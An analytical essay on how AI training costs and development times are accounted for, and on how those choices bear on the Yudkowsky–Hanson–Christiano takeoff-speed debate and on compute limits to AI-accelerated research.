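Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. The company hadn't published a training cost, but a figure of $4.6 million circulated that month. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* traces the figure to CNBC, which cited one unnamed source. An article from the United Nations University acknowledged that nobody had verified it but still took it as a sign that the advantage of owning huge amounts of computing power was "evaporating".

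A few days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered a question on Reddit about the figure. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) quotes him as saying that it was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments". He didn't give a figure of his own. DeepSeek defined what V3's figure covered, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether the $4.6 million covers pretraining, the later reasoning stages or both. Multiplying it by 5.6, as for Olmo 3, would therefore give a number that looks precise without our knowing what it measures.

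DeepSeek has since disclosed less about its training costs. The introduction to the V3 report included a table of costs, but the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has none, and its section on pretraining doesn't report GPU-hours. The paper does give the sizes of the two models and the number of training tokens, which is enough for a rough estimate. The calculation below assumes that DeepSeek performed as many operations per GPU-hour as it did for V3.

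| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Price at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million (reported) | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $16 million |

The V4 prices are much less certain than V3's. Techzine's *DeepSeek is back with V4, slashing agentic AI costs* reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the H800-hour may be a poor unit for pricing it. The V4 models also trained on inputs of up to a million tokens, which requires extra computation that the simple formula omits.

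V4's training was also less smooth. The V3 team reported never having to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. During V4's training, the team had to do so because of sudden jumps in the error, and the jumps still recurred. The team eventually controlled them with two techniques that it says it doesn't fully understand. One adds about 20% to the running time while active, so the software switches it on only after a jump.

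Coverage of V4 has focused on the price of using it rather than the cost of developing it. Techzine estimates that a complex task that used to cost $10 might now cost $1.50 to $2.50. The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai don't give the cost of individual training runs either.

The cost of a final run for V4 would also need a more careful definition than V3's did. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into the single model it released. Counting only the released model's own training would omit the reinforcement learning that produced much of its skill, while counting the specialists' training too would include several models that DeepSeek used only as teachers.

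## Dating a capability gain and judging whether it was sudden

People who quote the price of a final run often quote its length too. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for 57 days of training, and many people associate AlphaGo Zero with three days of self-play. Developers usually take much longer to gain an ability than to run the finished training recipe, and the measured development time depends on which dates the analyst picks.

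### Choosing the dates and the cost

To date a gain, an analyst needs a start date, an end date and a cost that covers the same period.

| Start date | Matching cost | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the final run | Price of the final run | How long the finished recipe takes to run |
| Release of the last published predecessor | Everything spent on the new system since then | How fast published ability advanced |
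| Start of the project | Total development cost | How long the ability took to develop |

The last published predecessor can be hard to identify, and it is safer to choose it by its score on the test in question than by its name. By version number, GPT-5's predecessor is GPT-4, which OpenAI released 29 months earlier. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only about half a year before GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably began GPT-4.5 as an attempt at a model called GPT-5.

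The end date can be the day the developer first measured the ability or the day it released or announced the system. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until January 2016. The date of first measurement is better for working out how long development took, unless the question is when anyone else could react, which depends on the release or announcement.

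The price of the final run may cover only the last few weeks of the time since the previous model. People often make the mistake of combining the two figures, as in "six months and $5 million," which sounds like a six-month project that cost $5 million.

### A 45-point gain

Suppose a lab has published a model that scores 40 on some test. Over the next 36 months it spends $100 million, and then it releases a model that scores 85. The final training run takes the last month and costs $5 million.

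Final-run accounting gives a gain of 45 points in one month, at 9 points per million dollars. Full accounting gives 1.25 points a month, at 0.45 points per million dollars. Counting only the final run therefore makes the gain appear 36 times as fast and 20 times cheaper.

Another problem with the figure of 45 points a month is that it divides the difference between two models' scores by the time it took to train one of them. If the final run started from random parameters, the new model went from guessing to 85 in that month, and it would have done so whether the old model scored 40 or 84. The rate makes sense only if the lab trained the old model further. DeepSeek did something like that when it trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, but the length of that run leaves out the time DeepSeek spent finding the method.

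Now suppose the lab also tested several versions that it never published. The table gives two possible histories with the same budget.

| Month | Spent so far | Score, steady progress | Score, late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 | $12 million | 50 | 41 |
| 18 | $35 million | 61 | 41 |
| 27 | $65 million | 72 | 42 |
| 35 | $95 million | 80 | 43 |
| 36 | $100 million | 85 | 85 |

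If progress was steady, the lab saw scores rise gradually from 40 to 85, although outsiders saw a jump. Even the fastest month, the last one, added only 5 points. If the jump came late, 42 of the 45 points arrived in the last month, so final-run accounting would be almost right about the speed. Both histories average 1.25 points a month, so an outsider who knows only the total time and total cost can't tell which one happened. The outsider also needs dated scores on the same test for the versions in between.

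The scale used to measure performance also matters, because steady progress on one scale can look sudden on another. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points. If a Go program starts 400 points below the human champion and gains 200 points a year, its expected share of wins rises from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and then 91%. Its rating rises at the same rate throughout, but people who only notice who wins the match will remember a single year in which machines overtook humans.

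### When the choice changes a trend

Forecasters often care more about how fast costs are growing than how high they are. Total computing cost is the price of the final run times the development multiplier, so its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Leaving out development therefore gives the wrong growth rate only if the multiplier changes, since with a constant multiplier every cost is too low by the same factor.

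| | Start | Two years later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $10 million | $90 million | 3× |
| Total, multiplier stays at 4 | $40 million | $360 million | 3× |
| Total, multiplier rises from 2 to 6 | $20 million | $540 million | 5.2× |
| Total, multiplier falls from 6 to 2 | $60 million | $180 million | 1.7× |

The Allen Institute's multiplier, measured in electricity, rose from 1.5 for its earlier models to 5.3 for Olmo 3. Such changes also affect estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Amodei's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold each year refers to the cost of training a model. If developers had doubled their experiments relative to their final runs over the same year, the total cost would have fallen only twofold.

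Even a constant ratio between total development cost and the cost of the final training run matters when costs are approaching a fixed limit. An OpenAI analysis found that the computing used in the largest experiments had doubled every 3.5 months, growing 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* calculated that developers could afford to continue that trend for at most 3.5 to 10 more years, depending on how much they were willing to spend. If total development cost were five times the cost of the final run, a budget that had to cover all of it would run out about 2.3 doublings, or eight months, sooner.

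The choice of models can distort a trend as much as the choice of costs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute used to train the largest models was growing fivefold a year, or 56-fold over two and a half years. But the largest models weren't always the best, and most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

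Epoch concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. But OpenAI's spending on research computing, which covers both experiments and final runs, was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

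Epoch explains the smaller run by a change in post-training. Until recently, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it possible to cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training give way to $20 million and $2 million, so the final run becomes about nine times cheaper. (The amounts are only illustrative. Epoch's separate estimate for GPT-4.5's final run is about $400 million.)

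Developers had to do a lot of testing to learn how to use the new methods. Suppose the $202 million run had needed $600 million of experiments, and the $22 million run had needed $900 million. The total would have risen from $802 million to $922 million while the cost of the final run fell by almost 90%. The multiplier, which is the total cost divided by the cost of the final run, would have risen from 4 to 42. Anyone following only final runs would conclude that OpenAI had suddenly found a way to build a better model for far less money.

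The $9 billion is a projection from press reports and covers all of OpenAI's research for the year, much of it budgeted for after GPT-5's release in August, so it isn't the cost of GPT-5. Even so, the two measures probably moved in opposite directions, which is a more serious problem than a difference in the size of the change. Epoch expected the drop in final-run compute to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon be as expensive as pretraining, and further growth would again require much larger runs.

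### What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argued

These choices of dates and costs matter most in the debate about takeoff speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could pass human ability very quickly, debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades.

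Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself until it far exceeds human ability.) Much of his argument is about the system's simplicity. He understood Hanson to be saying that capable AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts from different companies. AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network from a single lab, discarded everything people had learned about Go, and played better than earlier versions.

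Yudkowsky also bases an argument about speed on two periods. One is the two years in which Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. The other is the three days of self-play, which he compares with the centuries people took to learn the game.

He gives no cost for either period. He mentions four TPUs, the hardware AlphaGo Zero used in its matches, but never argues that the program was cheap to develop. Showing that DeepMind spent far more than the final run cost therefore doesn't refute him.

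Accounting for development time also doesn't change the two-year period much, because the period begins around the Fan Hui match and includes the work on AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. An analyst could start earlier, since DeepMind had already built AlphaGo Fan by then, but Yudkowsky was dating the rise in playing strength, not the start of the project.

The three days are a fair measure of how quickly a finished program can learn Go, and Yudkowsky uses them that way. Going from weak Go programs to superhuman ones took longer, because people had to design the program first. The comparison with centuries of human play also leaves out how much AlphaGo Zero practiced. It played 4.9 million games in those three days by playing many of them at once.

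Hanson's reply was about breadth and didn't mention cost either. He had agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. Computer science already had simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Software that does many different things usually combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and he expected the same of human-level AI. On this view, whether DeepMind needed three days or ten years makes little difference, because Go is a narrow task.

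Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI than the powerful AI itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that version would already transform the world. In a shorter version of the case, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a later discussion, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

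This basic argument concerns weaker predecessors and their effects. Christiano made his argument about rising spending later, in online conversations with Yudkowsky about takeoff in late 2021. Yudkowsky wondered what a graph of progress in Go would look like around the time of AlphaGo. Christiano said he would look at how fast Elo ratings rose with time or research spending. He attributed the rapid progress to "extremely little investment in playing better go" beforehand. He said a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a field moves from "an individual programmer to a large lab".

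Suppose a Go program gains 200 Elo points each time the effort behind it doubles. If hobbyists double their effort every year, the best program improves by 200 points a year. Then a large company arrives and spends 32 times as much within one year. That is five doublings, so the best program gains 1,000 points. The gain breaks sharply from the trend on a graph of strength against time, but fits the trend on a graph of strength against spending.

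Christiano's explanation is about how much effort went into the problem, so the right measure for testing it is total development cost, including staff. Using only the price of the final run would understate DeepMind's effort and make the jump harder to explain. Christiano gave no spending figures for Go programs and admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. His explanation is plausible, since DeepMind clearly put far more people and computing into Go than any hobbyist could, but he didn't test it.

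By Christiano's own estimate, AlphaGo was a real break from the earlier trend over time. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best version was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Part of the lead came from faster hardware during matches, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top. He first put the lead at about five years but eventually settled on about ten.

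The ratings DeepMind published for different versions lead to a similar conclusion. Between the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, the program gained about 2,040 points. That is about 1,360 points a year if the 40-day run was complete when DeepMind submitted its paper in April 2017, or 1,020 a year counting to publication in October 2017. The versions in between improved at a fairly even pace, gaining 595 points in the five months before the Lee Sedol match and another 1,119 in the ten months after it. So AlphaGo improved steadily over at least a year and a half, but at five to seven times the earlier rate.

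Yudkowsky distrusted this way of measuring and suspected that someone had chosen the scale in hindsight to make AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. But having the graph beforehand didn't make AlphaGo's win predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the same sort of trend in 2014 and guessed that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but they did it in two years.

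People closer to Go were surprised as well. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". But on the eve of the Lee Sedol match, less than two months after the Fan Hui result became public, forecasters on two prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Whether AlphaGo's win over Lee counts as a surprise therefore depends partly on whether the forecast was made before or after the Fan Hui result was announced.

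Christiano didn't expect transformative AI to follow AlphaGo's pattern, because a newcomer can spend 32 times as much as a few hobbyists but can't easily outspend an industry that already invests huge sums by the same factor. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the total to grow enormously. Spending has since grown, and Anthropic alone spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use in the first half of 2026.

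A crowded field makes a jump from sudden new spending less likely, but Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance might come from an area that few people had worked on. In November 2021 he pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from much less practice than earlier ones. One outside estimate had the closest earlier method needing about four times as much practice. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view. Christiano answered that earlier methods had probably improved by factors of two to four each year and that few people had been working on the problem.

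That answer is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the spending explanation. If someone can call a field uncrowded after a jump has happened, no jump can count against the explanation. Christiano accepted that he had to be more specific. He said his view would be in serious trouble if clever ideas in uncrowded fields produced big AI applications, and that the people testing it would have to specify how big the applications and how crowded the fields would be.

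### Why a long search can still end abruptly

Some arguments about sudden change don't depend on how long or expensive the search was.

Nobody has to repeat a successful search. In the 45-point case, the lab spent 36 months and $100 million, but anyone with the complete recipe could produce the same model in a month for $5 million. If twenty organizations got the recipe, they could all have the ability a month later for a combined $100 million, the same as the original project. The rerun's cost and duration are therefore the right figures for judging how fast the ability could spread, and the original $100 million would be misleading. Organizations without the recipe would need longer, but they could usually skip a good part of the search.

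A gain can also be gradual for a lab but sudden for the public, which sees only what the lab releases. If a lab keeps its intermediate versions to itself for three years, its staff see the score rise over that time, but its competitors, its users and the government see it jump from 40 to 85 in one day. Christiano acknowledged something like this when he said that usefulness would rise smoothly, with the size of the visible steps depending on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something". Gradual progress inside the lab gives outsiders extra time to prepare only if the lab publishes its intermediate scores along the way.

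A gradual gain can also be too fast to allow much preparation. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but which nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Each system would be only a little better than the last, but four years is a short time to change laws or retrain workers.

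Steady spending doesn't guarantee steady gains in ability. Yudkowsky compared AI with a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. An engineer could spend money at a constant rate, improving the reactor a little each month, and see almost nothing happen until the average number of further splits passed 1.

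Something similar might have happened in the late-jump version of the 45-point case, perhaps because the method worked only once the lab had every part in place. Yudkowsky made this point about AlphaGo too. He accepted that it had many technical predecessors, but said "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". The money spent on those predecessors belongs in the discovery cost, but ability wasn't necessarily rising while the developers were spending it.

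The reactor comparison shows only that such a threshold is possible. Yudkowsky's main evidence is that humans can do far more than chimpanzees, even though evolution had little time to change the human brain. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select animals for general usefulness, whereas AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful at every stage. He would therefore expect them to find and sell the weaker versions first. Knowing what a capability cost to develop wouldn't settle this disagreement.

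### Experiment compute and research by AI

The cost of experiments also affects forecasts of how much AI could speed up its own development. In a simple model Christiano described in 2021, AI output doubles once a year while people do the research. After AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after AI took over would fit into 12 months. Christiano considered this coherent but unlikely.

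For the series to continue, a lab would have to finish each round of research in half the time of the one before. AI might speed up thinking and programming that much, but experiments also need chips, and a lab can't double its chips every few months. Suppose a typical round of research takes ten days. People spend four of them planning, writing code and studying results, and the experiments run for the other six. If AI makes the human work 100 times faster, the round still takes 6.04 days, so research is only 1.7 times faster. If the AI also designs experiments that need a third as much computing, the round takes 2.04 days and research is 4.9 times faster.

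Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 is some evidence that experiments already limit development. Epoch believes that OpenAI didn't do more post-training because it would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the computing or time to run, or training data it lacked. Testing on larger models was especially slow and expensive. This is Epoch's inference, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Competition also pressed OpenAI to release the model soon, so more computing might not have changed the result.

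People who doubt that experiments seriously limit progress in algorithms point to history. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could do fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of those runs. If progress in algorithms depended on such experiments, it should have slowed over the past decade, and these skeptics see no slowdown.

Others reply that the leading labs have increased their budgets along with their runs. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments that each take 0.1% of it. The number of experiments at that relative scale hasn't fallen, at least within the company. This reply is convincing, but it depends on the hundredfold increase in spending. An AI that sped up research within a few months would have to work with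 roughly the chips its developer already had.

One participant in this discussion suspected that the largest runs now use a much bigger share of OpenAI's computing than they did in 2015, when the share was far below 10%. But by the estimate Denain and Wu used, all of OpenAI's final runs together took only about 10% of its research computing budget in 2024.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much hardware matters compared with better software. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the hardware would bring a given result forward by about three months, and he expected software to matter more and more as AI approached human level. Christiano guessed that doubling spending on computing was worth about a year of software progress. A shortage of chips would do little to slow an AI doing research if Yudkowsky is right, but would slow it much more if Christiano is. Both numbers were quick guesses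 in conversation, and neither was specifically about chips for experiments.

A high development multiplier is compatible with either view. Finding a good recipe may take a huge number of experiments, in which case an AI researcher would need them too, or human researchers may run many experiments that a better researcher could skip. If an AI could choose so well that it needed no experiments, a lab with a multiplier of 5 could do five times as many final runs on the same chips, which is the most it could gain from skipping experiments alone. To go further without more chips, the AI would have to find algorithms that also needed less compute for the final runs, and it would need some way to check that they worked.
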